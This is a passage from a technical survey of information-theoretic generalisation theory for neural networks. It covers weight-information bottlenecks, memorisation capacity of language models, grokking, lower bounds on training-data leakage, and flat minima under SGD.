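where Z is the constant that makes G sum to one. Writing out KL(Q‖G) and rearranging gives

E_Q[L_S] + β KL(Q‖P) = β KL(Q‖G) − β log Z.

The last term doesn't depend on Q, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the best Q is G. If β = 1, G is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, because e^{−L_S(w)} is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the training labels.

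In *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) derive the same form for the objective with I(W;S) itself. Here P has to be Q̄, which depends on the solution, so the formula gives a condition the solution must satisfy, not a method for computing it.

### A threshold at β = 1 for random labels

Suppose that all the labels are random draws from ten classes. They don't depend on the inputs or on θ, so the intrinsic error is n log 10 and the sufficiency term is zero. The efficiency term can't be negative, and the overfitting term is at most I(W;S). Therefore

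training loss + β I(W;S) ≥ n log 10 + (β − 1) I(W;S).

If β is above 1, the right-hand side is smallest when I(W;S) = 0, so the best network stores nothing and guesses. If β is below 1, every extra nat in the weights lowers the right-hand side, until the weights hold all n log 10 nats and the loss reaches zero. Storing one label lowers the loss by 2.30 nats and raises the penalty by 2.30β nats. These amounts are the same for every label, so the best network stores either all the labels or none of them, and it switches abruptly between the two at β = 1.

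The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the training set, the architecture or the number of classes. With 100 classes, storing a label adds 4.61β nats to the penalty and lowers the data-fit loss by 4.61 nats. The threshold assumes that the weights store labels without waste. If a network needs c nats to store a label that contains 2.30 nats of information, memorising stops lowering the total loss at β = 2.30/c.

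### Why real labels leave room above 1

With real labels, one rule covers many examples. Suppose a rule takes 10,000 nats to store and correctly predicts all the labels of 50,000 ten-class examples. It reduces the loss by 115,129 nats, which exceeds its penalty of 10,000β for any β up to 11.5. Storing the labels individually reduces the loss by more than the penalty only for β below 1. Between these values, the best network learns the rule and stores no individual labels. With 500,000 examples, the upper limit rises to 115, because the rule takes the same number of nats to store and reduces the loss by ten times as much.

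Many patterns fall between a rule and a single label. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* describes them with a "structure function", which gives the lowest training loss a model can reach with a given amount of complexity. At first the loss falls steeply, because simple models classify the easy examples correctly. Once the model has captured everything the examples share, each further nat of complexity reduces the loss by only one nat. Random labels have no shared structure, so their loss falls at this rate from the start.

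Minimising the loss plus β times the complexity picks the point on the curve where the slope is −β. Any β above 1 therefore stops the model before it starts memorising. For this reason, *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) uses the information in the weights at β = 1 as the amount of structure in a task. No algorithm can compute the structure function in general, so researchers estimate it by training networks at many values of β.

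On some tasks, a model provably has to store individual examples to be accurate, so a penalty in the range above 1 can make it less accurate by preventing that storage.

### The experiments of 2018

Achille and Soatto tested the threshold on CIFAR-10 after giving every photograph a random label. They trained a small version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the weight bottleneck as its objective and the divergence from their log-uniform prior as the penalty. They varied β and the number of photographs. Each run made 360 passes through the data, in batches of 500 to keep the noise from SGD small. For various training set sizes, the network switched from overfitting to underfitting near β = 1.

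They then trained the small AlexNet, a network made only of convolutions (All-CNN) and a ResNet on 10,000 randomly labelled photographs, with β between 0.01 and 100. All three switched sharply at similar values of β, a little below 1. The theory had predicted this threshold without any fitted constant, which makes this result the strongest evidence in the paper.

To measure how much information memorising adds to the weights, they fixed β at 0.1, used 30,000 photographs and randomised a growing share of the labels. The information in the weights rose with the share of random labels. When all the labels were random, the increase was about 3 nats per example, compared with the 2.30 nats in a label. The arbitrary constant in their measure cancels out of this increase. If memorising a label takes 3 nats, the threshold for β should be about 0.77, which fits the switches just below 1. The agreement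 is only rough, since at β = 0.1 the penalty is too weak to force the network to store labels efficiently.

With the true labels, the network could still overfit when β was below 1, but for a wide range of β values above 1 it fitted the data without overfitting. The information it needed levelled off as the training set grew, at a value that depended on the dataset. Test accuracy was highest near β = 1.

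Achille and Soatto also compared weight information with the number of weights as a measure of complexity. They trained All-CNN on CIFAR-10 with ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and multiplied the number of filters in every layer. Test error levelled off as the network grew, although classical theory predicts that it should eventually rise. When they instead fixed the network's size and varied β, test error followed a U shape, with underfitting at large β and overfitting at small β.

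The U shape is weaker evidence than the threshold. Any penalty that helps at moderate strength produces a U, because too much prevents learning and too little has no effect. The experiment shows that limiting the information in the weights is a workable way to control complexity, but not that it works better than, say, limiting the size of the weights.

### Information about wrong labels

Much of what weights hold about a training set may be harmless. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, split it into information about the inputs and information about the labels given the inputs:

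I(W;S) = I(W;Xⁿ) + I(W;Yⁿ|Xⁿ).

They argue for reducing the label part first. If a network fits noise in its labels, the label part grows in proportion to n, so Xu and Raginsky's bound stops improving with more data.

They prove that a network with little label information must make mistakes on its own training set. Let r be the expected share of training labels that it gets wrong, k the number of classes and H(r) the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability r. Then

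H(r) + r log(k − 1) ≥ [H(Yⁿ|Xⁿ) − I(W;Yⁿ|Xⁿ)] / n.

The left side is the most information per example that could be needed to correct the network's predictions: H(r) nats to mark which ones are wrong, and log(k − 1) nats to give the right class for each of those. The right side is the label uncertainty that the weights have not removed. If there are ten classes and 80% of the labels are wrong, a network that stores no information about the label noise gets at least 80% of its training labels wrong, and one that stores one bit of it per example gets at least 40.5% wrong. A training error of 80% is the best outcome here, because the network has then ignored all the wrong labels.

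Their training method, LIMIT, tries to keep label information out of the weights. In ordinary training, labels influence the weights through gradients, which determine each small change. LIMIT trains an auxiliary network to predict these gradients from the image and the classifier's output, without using the label, and updates the classifier with only the predicted gradients. The accuracies below are for correctly labelled test images. Clothing1M is a collection of a million clothing photographs whose training labels were already unreliable.

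| Dataset | Wrong training labels | Ordinary training | Best LIMIT variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80% | 87.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 69.0% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 40% | 44.9% | 60.8% |
| Clothing1M | about 40% | 68.9% | 71.4% |

A classifier can learn from labels that are 80% wrong because the true class is still the most common, with 20% of the labels compared with about 9% for each wrong class. In the same MNIST setting, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay didn't prevent memorisation. LIMIT's gains on Clothing1M were small, and DMI, a rival loss function designed for noisy labels, did about as well, with 71.2%.

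LIMIT doesn't remove all label information, because the auxiliary network trains on the labels and can memorise them and pass them on. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that penalising the size of the predicted gradients was essential for preventing memorisation. They first tried penalising the information in the gradients directly, as the theory suggests, but this performed much worse.

Wang and colleagues went back to the total, I(W;S), and looked for an estimate cheap enough to use during training. They assume that P and Q are Gaussians with proportional covariances, which leaves only a term for how far training moved the weights:

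n (w* − w₀)ᵀ F (w* − w₀),

where w₀ is the prior's mean, which they get from an initial round of training, w* is the weights afterwards and F is the Fisher information matrix. Moving a weight adds little to the estimate if the outputs hardly depend on it. The formula gives information only up to a constant factor, so it can compare training runs but can't be put into a bound on test error.

The estimate rose and test accuracy fell as more of CIFAR-10's labels were corrupted. For a network trained on MNIST, the estimate fell as the network became wider, as did the gap between training and test accuracy, while the size of the weights grew. It is harder to explain with the theory why the estimate fell as more randomly labelled images were added, although the network still fitted nearly all of them. Storing more labels takes more information, so in this case the estimate can't have been tracking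 the total amount stored.

They also used the prior from the estimate in a training method that adds noise to each SGD step, so that it samples weights approximately from the Gibbs distribution. On a VGG network, an older image classifier, the method raised test accuracy from 77.0% to 80.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.1% to 56.5% on CIFAR-100. Dropout reached 79.0% on CIFAR-10 and 52.3% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 accuracies are low compared with the 92.7% that Harutyunyan and colleagues' ordinary network reached with the true labels, so the gains might not carry over to well-tuned networks.

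### How much a language model can store

Language models are usually trained without an explicit penalty on the information in their weights, but the number of weights limits how much a model can store. Morris and colleagues measured this limit with strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains 704 bits, and knowing one string doesn't help to predict another.

They trained GPT-style models of various sizes on datasets of various sizes and added up the memorised bits. Each model memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity mentioned earlier. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the extra precision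 stored little more data. These figures are lower limits, because a better training procedure might fit more into the same weights.

*Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to measure capacity with random labels. If a single predictor replaces a family of models and must do nearly as well as whichever member turns out to fit the labels best, its worst-case excess loss over that member is the family's redundancy. Redundancy measures how many different datasets the family can fit. Cheng proves that it is at least the average amount by which the family can reduce its loss on random labels.

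For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues counted as memorisation only the bits that a model saved compared with their reference model. This measure rose with the size of the training set at first, then fell once the data exceeded the model's capacity. Loss on new text rose as the data approached capacity and fell rapidly beyond it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store its examples separately has to use the same information for several of them, which leads to generalisation.

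They also tested whether models could complete training passages word for word from the first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small datasets completed every passage. Models trained on large datasets completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, so their remaining successes came from the text being predictable, not from storage.

By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. One such model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could store about 0.002 bits per token. It can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction of its data, though it could still store some passages exactly.

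### Rival estimates of capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter in models trained on invented biographies when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the 2-bit figure with that of Morris and colleagues into a range of 2 to 4 bits, and uses this range to relate a model's size to the number of facts it can store. Two newer studies suggest that no single range holds for all models and methods.

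Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact in a random list. Each fact was a link such as "Paris, capital of, France", but with the last item picked at random. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to two-layer transformers that had to learn random labels for very short inputs.

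| Study | Models | What they memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GPT-style, 1 to 8 layers | random strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral | invented biographies | about 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | GPT-style, 1 layer | random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | small transformers, 2 layers | random labels | 0.785 |

The studies measure slightly different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit a model saves, even on strings it only partly remembers, while Basareh and colleagues require perfect recall of the whole list. The range for the Basareh study covers lists of at least 1,560 facts, and shorter lists gave lower values.

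The choice of which parameters to count matters even more. In the experiment with the longest list, 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, 99% of the parameters were in the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each entity. The rest of the network had 4,617 parameters, while the facts contained about 700,000 bits. Counting all parameters gives 2.2 bits per parameter, but leaving out the embedding table gives about 150. This is why Basareh and colleagues can report that capacity grows exponentially with the network's width, although the number of bits per parameter hardly changes for long lists.

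Their results also depended heavily on the training procedure. They allowed up to 40,000 passes through the facts and tuned many training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, long lists needed much wider networks. The fully tuned networks could also exploit regularities, so a narrower network was enough if every fact came with its mirror image, as with "is a sibling of". This advantage disappeared with the limited tuning. A test on random data therefore measures how much a particular training procedure can store in the weights, which may be well below what they could hold.

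### Memorising and generalising at different speeds

The weight bottleneck compares finished networks without accounting for training time. Training time matters in grokking, where a network fits its training set early but starts to do well on new examples only much later. The standard example is arithmetic modulo a prime p, such as division, in which numbers wrap around at p. A network can store the table of answers, which grows with p, or learn the rule, which can be much more compact.

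Morris and colleagues write that grokking begins when a model's capacity is full. Song and Ye tested how far capacity explains grokking by training transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for each of several primes. For p = 113, the training half has 6,328 entries of 6.8 bits each, about 43,000 bits in total. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a model needs about 55,000 parameters to store them. Many models with more than enough capacity generalised without any delay, so room to memorise is not enough to cause grokking, in which a model memorises first and generalises later.

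Song and Ye explain this by the relative speeds of memorising and generalising. For each model size, they measured how long the model took to memorise random labels with the same information content as the training table, and how long it took to generalise on the real table. Small models generalised faster than they memorised, so there was no delay. As the models grew, memorisation time fell more steeply than generalisation time. Once memorising became faster than generalising, the models began to grok.

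Memorisation time depended mainly on the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill. By the fitted formula, filling 10% takes about 37 passes through the data, and filling 50% takes about 3,100. This would explain why larger models memorise the same data faster, since it fills a smaller share of their capacity.

Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times crossed correlated closely with the size at which all ten training runs began to show a delay. The crossing overestimated that size by about 48%, and the error changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating for each one. The measured time to generalise may also include some memorising. Extrapolating the formulas gave a prediction that no model size would consistently grok for primes above about 168. The experiments found five exceptions, at primes up to 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

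More data should favour the rule, since it makes the table longer without making the rule more complex. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured this effect in small networks on modular arithmetic. The time to grok fell as the 2.04th power of the fraction of the table used for training, but only as the 0.27th power of the network's width, so 41% more data halved the time, while doubling the width shortened it by a factor of only 1.2. The exponent for width is uncertain because it comes from three widths.

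## Why accurate learners sometimes must store their data

Xu and Raginsky proved that low weight information guarantees a small generalisation gap, but a small gap doesn't require low information. The average of n Gaussian examples has a tiny gap even though I(W;S) is infinite. This example doesn't rule out an equally accurate learner that stores little information. For several simple problems, though, every accurate learner stores so much information about its training set on some data distribution that the bounds become very loose or vacuous.

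### Learning a cutoff

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) describes the earliest results, which concern the cutoff problem from an earlier section, where the label is "yes" for every input above an unknown number. Bassily and colleagues (2018) found limits for learners that return a cutoff with the fewest training errors. Livni and Moran (2020) then proved that every learner, whatever form its answer takes, must leak an unbounded amount of information in some cases, even though the earlier section showed that the problem is easy.

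Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) point out in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that these lower bounds, though unbounded, grow at most with the logarithm of the number of bits in an example, so moving from 32-bit to 64-bit inputs adds only a constant. The CMI of a simple cutoff learner also stays small, as the earlier section showed, so the problem here is with the Shannon measure.

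### Many weights and few examples

In stochastic convex optimisation, a learner sees n examples z and chooses weights w, a list of d numbers, to minimise the expected value of the loss f(w,z). For every z, the loss is convex in w, so it has no separate valleys. Its slope is limited, and the weights must lie within a ball around zero. SGD gets within ε of the best expected loss using on the order of 1/ε² examples, however large d is, and no method can do this with fewer in general. Some other methods that fit the training examples just as well overfit unless n grows with d. The setting is therefore a simplified version of the puzzle about neural networks, in which there are many more weights than examples and the results depend on the training method.

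*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) studies gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set. Each of the n training examples is a list of d random zeros and ones, with d = 1.5 × n² × 2ⁿ. With 20 examples, d is about 629 million, and about 600 positions are zero in every example by chance. Gradient descent moves the weights at those positions to a size of 0.005 and leaves the others much closer to zero, so an observer can read the positions from the weights. Given two candidates, one of which was used in training, the observer can check which has zeros at all 600 positions. The chance that the unused candidate does too is 2^(−600).

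For large n, the CMI is therefore of order n bits, which is its maximum up to a constant factor, and I(W;S) is of order n³. The true gap is of order 1/√n.

Adding noise to the weights doesn't help. Hiding a weight of 0.005 takes noise of about the same size. But noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00004 on each of 629 million weights has a total length of about 1, the radius of the ball. Noise that long changes the loss by a constant amount. PAC-Bayes bounds that put the same Gaussian noise on every weight fail for this reason. Dziugaite and Roy gave each weight its own variance, a case this result does not cover.

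That problem is artificial, and the result covers one algorithm. Livni proved a lower bound for every learner on a much more natural problem. Each example is a point whose d coordinates are all ±1/√d, and the loss is the squared distance from w to the point. For any learner that reaches accuracy ε with n examples, there is a distribution on which I(W;S) is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithmic factors. When ε is of order 1/√n, this lower bound is of order d/n^3.5, so Xu and Raginsky's bound becomes vacuous once d exceeds order n^4.5. But the true generalisation gap is at most of order 1/√n for every d.

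Because of the factor n^3.5, the lower bound on information falls as n grows. Feldman and colleagues consider this mostly an artefact of the proof, since natural algorithms hold on the order of d bits for any n. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) point out in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that a learner could hold d bits by copying a single example, so Livni's bound doesn't show how many examples the learner stores. They therefore use the CMI, to which each example contributes at most one bit.

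The problem has the same points but uses the loss −⟨w,z⟩, where ⟨w,z⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The best weights point in the direction of the data's mean. If d is at least of order n² log n, every learner that reliably reaches accuracy ε has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² for some distribution. An efficient learner also needs order 1/ε² examples, so its weights reveal a constant fraction of the maximum n bits, and the CMI bound stops shrinking as n grows. If the loss is also strongly convex (it curves upwards at a minimum rate), the number of examples and the CMI required are both of order 1/ε. The variants of CMI that consider one pair at a time have the same lower bounds.

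More data than necessary loosens the constraint. If 100 examples are enough for an accuracy of 0.1, a learner with 10,000 examples can pick 100 at random and ignore the rest, so its CMI is at most 100 bits. When the maximum slope and the radius are both 1, the CMI bound on the gap is 0.24, which is not vacuous but is still larger than 0.1.

Attias and colleagues construct an observer who sees the weights and one candidate example, and who identifies order 1/ε² of the training examples while rarely mistaking a fresh example for a training one. The high CMI therefore doesn't come only from traces too faint for an observer to identify any single example. Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, need a dimension d of only order n log(1/ξ) to identify training examples with a false-positive rate below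 ξ.

| Work | Learners covered | Loss | Number of weights d | What the weights must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haghifam and colleagues | gradient descent | purpose-built | 1.5 n² 2ⁿ | CMI of order n, I(W;S) of order n³ |
| Livni | all accurate learners | squared distance | any | I(W;S) of order d/(ε⁵n⁶) |
| Attias and colleagues | all reliably accurate learners | −⟨w,z⟩ | at least order n² log n | CMI of order 1/ε² |
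| Voitovych and colleagues | all learners accurate on average | linear | at least order n log(1/ξ) | membership of order 1/ε² examples |

Voitovych and colleagues also compare these learners with differentially private ones, whose output hardly changes if one training example changes, so an observer can't tell whether training used it. The best private learners reach an error of order 1/√n + √d/n, ignoring logarithms. If d = 100n, the second term is ten times the first. Any learner that beats the private ones by more than a logarithmic factor leaves order 1/ε² examples identifiable. Classification is different, because some accurate learners for cutoffs let an observer identify only a constant number of examples, however large n is.

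### Fingerprinting

The proofs of the lower bounds for all accurate learners use fingerprinting, a technique from research on privacy attacks. It shows that if a learner's output tracks an unknown mean, that output must also correlate with the individual training examples.

In one coordinate, each example has the value +1 or −1, and the mean is p. The learner gives this coordinate the weight f, and g(p) is the average of f over training sets when the mean is p.

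1. The training values x₁, …, x_n have probability ∏(1 + p x_i)/2. The derivative of the logarithm of this probability with respect to p is Σ(x_i − p)/(1 − p²).
2. It follows that (1 − p²) g′(p) = E[f Σ(x_i − p)]. The right side measures how much the weight leans towards this sample's departures from the true mean.
3. Now average both sides over a prior for p with density proportional to (1 − p²)^(κ/2 − 1), where a larger κ keeps p closer to zero. Integrating the left side by parts gives

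E[f Σ(x_i − p)] = κ E[f p].

A low loss requires the weights to point towards the mean, so f and p must have the same sign on average. This makes the right side positive, so the left side must be positive too.

If the mean has a length of order 1/√n, about the smallest that n examples can detect, then κ is of order n. Summing over the d coordinates then shows that an accurate learner's weights have an average inner product of order 1/√n with the training examples' departures from the mean. For a fresh example, this inner product is random, with a typical size of at most about 1/√d. If d is much larger than n, an observer can therefore tell training examples from fresh ones.

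The averaging over p is necessary because a learner could always return the best weights for one distribution without looking at any data, and those weights would contain no information about the training set. The theorems therefore assume accuracy on a whole family of distributions, and show that for at least one of them the learner's weights must contain information about the training set.

### The sample mean

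Yueksel works through an example where a single subtraction shows the leak. The loss is ‖w‖²/2 − ⟨w,z⟩, and the weights that minimise the training loss are the average of the training examples, Z̄. For each pair of candidates, the unused one's loss minus the training example's loss is

⟨Z̄, Z_train − Z_unused⟩.

Z̄ contains Z_train/n, and ⟨Z_train, Z_train⟩ = 1, so the difference contains a term of 1/n. The other terms are inner products of unrelated vectors, and their total is typically about √(2/(nd)) if the mean of the data is zero. An observer who doesn't know which candidate is which sees +1/n or −1/n plus this random part, and can guess from the sign. For n = 1,000:

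| Dimension d | Term from the training example | Typical size of the rest | Chance that the sign gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.0045 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 76% |
| 64,000 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | nearly 100% |

Raising the dimension increases the information in the loss differences from almost nothing to nearly one bit per pair, but the average generalisation gap is 0.001 in every row.

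This result extends beyond the sample mean. Yueksel proves that any learner that is accurate on every problem in a family leaks order n bits through its loss differences on at least one of them. The theorem covers linear predictors with a smooth convex loss, such as the logistic loss, with or without a penalty on large weights. It assumes that the learner keeps its weights in the ball and has the smallest workable number of examples, and that d is at least a constant multiple of n. The gap is at most 4L/√n, where L is the maximum slope of the loss.

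The guaranteed constant is only about 0.0004 bits per pair in the simplest case, or 4 bits for 10,000 pairs. Measured leakage was much higher, at about 0.9 bits per pair for both the sample mean and a logistic version of it, with d = 64n and n between 50 and 3,000. For the sample mean, the standard loss-difference bound was at least 2.1, and between 128 and 6,290 times the true gap.

### Noise on the losses

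Suppose that the observer sees each loss difference with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ. For a fair coin, the information in a noisy reading is at least the square of the signal divided by 1.39 times the mean square of the reading, in bits. For Yueksel's learners, the signal and the typical loss difference are both of order ε, the learner's excess error. Noise leaves the signal unchanged and adds τ² to the mean square, so the total information is of order

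n / (1 + (τ/ε)²).

Yueksel proves an upper bound of the same order. Noise as large as ε leaves a constant fraction of a bit per pair, and noise ten times larger reduces the total about a hundredfold.

The mutual information between the weights and the data doesn't determine how well the leak survives noise. Yueksel compares the sample mean with a rescaled version, Z̄ divided by the 2/3 power of its length, which is the best fit for a different loss. Each can be calculated from the other, so they hold the same information about the data. But the rescaled weights are longer, which makes the loss differences larger. With a million examples and noise of 0.0001, the sample mean leaks at most 300 bits, while the rescaled version leaks at least 125,000 for one distribution.

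### Repairing the bounds

The loss-difference bound has the right order if it uses the typical loss difference instead of the largest possible one, but the typical difference bounds the generalisation gap by itself. In Yueksel's runs with the sample mean, this simpler bound exceeded the average gap by only 12–13%.

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, compress the weights by projecting them onto a few random directions and adding noise, then calculate the CMI of the result. Their bound also includes a term for any difference between the gaps of the original and compressed models. For the problem of Attias and colleagues, whose published theorem requires d of order n⁴ log n, a single direction is enough. For every learner, distribution and dimension, the bound on the gap becomes 8LR/√n, where R is the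 radius of the ball. The method also works for Livni's problem.

This shows that the CMI framework can give the right rate, but not that information explains it. For the loss −L⟨w,z⟩, the gap is exactly L⟨w, Z̄ − μ⟩, where μ is the true mean. It can't exceed LR times the length of Z̄ − μ, which averages at most 1/√n. This gives a bound of LR/√n on the average gap, eight times tighter than the CMI bound, without using information. Neither bound depends on whether the learner stores its data.

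Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that memorisation isn't necessary for good generalisation. They show that any learner for this problem has a compressed counterpart with nearly the same generalisation gap, from which no observer can identify a constant fraction of the training examples without also tending to flag examples that weren't used in training. This is compatible with the lower bounds, because the compressed weights exceed the length limit those theorems assume. The result also concerns only the gap, and a model with a small gap can still be inaccurate.

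The lower bounds concern the worst distribution in a family, so they don't show that a particular network trained on particular data holds much information. They therefore don't contradict the certificates in an earlier section, which researchers calculated for actual models and datasets. The lower bounds also require many weights. Yueksel proves that the leak at noise level ε can't reach order n bits if the number of weights d is much smaller than n/log n. For a language model trained on 20 tokens per weight, d is close to n/log n if each token counts as an example, and far above it if each document does. The theorem covers only linear predictors, so this comparison is at most a rough guide.

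### When storing an example helps

In the convex problems, the weights must reveal which examples were used in training, at about one bit per example. Some classification problems require a learner to store much of the examples' content. Brown and colleagues constructed one in which every accurate learner must store on the order of nd bits about n examples with d yes/no features each, which is a constant fraction of the training set.

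The argument concerns classes with only one training example. Suppose there are 10,000 binary features, and members of a class share the same values for 300 of them and are random in the rest. A new member agrees with the stored example on about 5,150 features and a non-member on about 5,000, and each count typically varies by about 50. Counting agreements therefore classifies about 93% of cases correctly. But a single example doesn't show which 300 features matter, and a learner that keeps only 1,000 features, picked at random, classifies only about 68% correctly. So an accurate learner has to store the irrelevant features along with the relevant ones.

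Feldman and colleagues studied how the required memorisation changes with the number of examples per class, n. They measured excess memorisation, I(W;S|θ), which excludes what the weights hold about the class itself. In Brown and colleagues' problem, a second example lets the learner discard every feature on which the two differ. The required storage falls like d/4ⁿ, so each further example cuts it about fourfold. When the learner must instead distinguish points in a Gaussian cluster from points around the origin, the requirement falls only like d/n. Simple algorithms come within logarithmic factors of both limits.

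The proof uses a stronger form of the data processing inequality. In the coin example from the first section, the toss A and the report B agree nine times in ten, so their correlation is 0.8. Anything computed from B alone holds at most 0.8² = 0.64 times as much information about A as about B. In the proof, A is a new point from the Gaussian cluster and B is the one training example. Their coordinates have a correlation of 1/√d, so the factor is 1/d. A classifier with an error below one third must hold some constant amount of information about new points from the cluster, so it must hold about d times that amount about the training example. With n examples, the factor rises to about n/d.

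Feldman and colleagues argue that natural data contain many groups with only a few examples each, and that language models face the same problem when they predict the next word in an unusual context. In their model of such data, the groups with the fewest examples add the most to the required memorisation.

The weight bottleneck handles such rare groups badly. If a network must store all 10,000 bits of an example to recognise its class, this adds 6,931 nats to the penalty at β = 1. With 1,000 classes, learning that example's label lowers the training loss by only 6.9 nats compared with guessing. The network that minimises this objective would therefore fail to recognise new members of the class unless β were below about 0.001, and at that β it would also store random labels.

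## Whether ordinary training keeps weight information low

Most certificates for real networks cover models that researchers compressed or trained with a bound as the objective. Ordinary training uses SGD with no penalty on weight information, so the theory explains ordinary networks only if SGD keeps the information low by itself. The usual argument is that SGD tends to settle in flat minima, and that the weights at a flat minimum contain little information.

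### Flat minima and coarse weights

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber suggested in 1997 that weights at a flat minimum take fewer bits to store, because rounding them has little effect on the loss. Achille and Soatto used this idea to derive a bound in their model, where each weight w_i is multiplied by random noise. If the logarithm of the noise has variance α_i, the weight contains −½ log α_i nats of information, up to an arbitrary constant.

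1. Near a minimum, the noise on weight i raises the expected loss by about ½ α_i w_i² H_ii, where H_ii is the curvature of the loss in the direction of that weight.
2. More noise also lowers the information penalty, −(β/2) log α_i. The sum of the two is smallest at α_i = β/(w_i² H_ii).
3. The weights then contain ½ Σ log(w_i² H_ii/β) nats.
4. An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. For k weights, the total in step 3 is therefore at most (k/2) [log ‖w‖² + log tr(H) − log(k²β)].

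(As with the Gaussian formula, Achille and Soatto have β/2 where β stands here. Their statement of the result also multiplies the last logarithm by k, but their proof does not.)

With β = 1, a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 100 contains 1.61 nats of information. Reducing the curvature to 25 removes 0.69 nats, or one bit, and the same reduction across a million weights lowers the bound by 693,000 nats.

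Step 4 is loose if a few weights have most of the curvature. Suppose 1,000 weights have the same size, but ten have a curvature of 1,000 and the rest have a curvature of 1. The bound then exceeds the total in step 3 by about 1.2 nats per weight. Trained networks have a few sharp directions and many flat ones, as Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*.

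The converse of the result is false, because weights with little information can be at a sharp minimum. Step 3 depends only on the product w_i² H_ii, so a weight of 0.01 with a curvature of 10,000 contains as much information as a weight of 1 with a curvature of 1. A sharp minimum that generalises well therefore does not contradict the result.

### Rescaling the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2017. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into a layer of these units by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 changes the curvature but not the network's outputs. Repeating this can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, so sharpness alone can't determine test error.

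The smallest example is a network with two weights that outputs w₁w₂x and should output 1 when x = 1. Its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

| | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature along w₁ and w₂ | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 100 |
| Information by step 3, with β = 1 | 0 nats | 0 nats |
| Bound from step 4, with β = 1 | 0 nats | 7.8 nats |

Multiplying a weight by c divides its curvature by c², so the rescaling cancels out in step 3. The noise in this model is proportional to the weight. The bound in step 4 uses the total curvature and the total size of the weights separately, so rescaling changes it, although it remains true. Achille and Soatto add that invariance under other ways of rewriting the weights depends on the constant that they ignore.

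The Shannon information I(W;S) doesn't change under any fixed, invertible transformation of the weights, by the data processing inequality applied in both directions. But SGD does depend on the scale of the weights, so some of its preference for flat minima may be a preference among weights that compute the same function, and such a preference can't affect test error.

### Minibatch noise as a temperature

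SGD estimates the gradient of the training loss from a small random batch of B examples, so the estimate contains noise whose variance is proportional to 1/B. With learning rate η, each step adds noise of variance proportional to η²/B to the weights. Moving the weights a given distance along the gradient takes about 1/η steps, over which the noise adds up to a variance proportional to η/B. Achille and colleagues treat η/B as the temperature T of a physical system. Doubling the learning rate should therefore have the same effect as halving the batch size, as long as the steps are small.

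A formula from physics gives the average time that noise takes to push the weights out of a minimum w* over the lowest pass, w_s:

time = (2π/|λ|) √(|F(w_s)|/|F(w*)|) exp([L_S(w_s) − L_S(w*)]/T),

where λ is the negative curvature at the pass and |F| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. If two minima are equally deep but one has a determinant 100 times larger, the weights leave it ten times sooner.

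Moving the determinants into the exponent shows that the noise favours weights with a low "free energy", L_S + (T/2) log|F|. Under the Gaussian formula from an earlier section, the weight bottleneck has nearly the same form, with β in place of T, so a higher temperature would act like a larger penalty on information. On this reading, ordinary training must correspond to a β below about 1, because SGD fits random labels and the weight bottleneck's best network does not fit them above that threshold.

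The formula holds for small steps and isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction. Minibatch noise is far from isotropic, and Achille and colleagues state that the result does not apply to SGD. They rely instead on experiments and on later work that extends the result to other kinds of noise. Their argument requires only a tendency towards flatter minima at higher temperatures, not the exact escape time.

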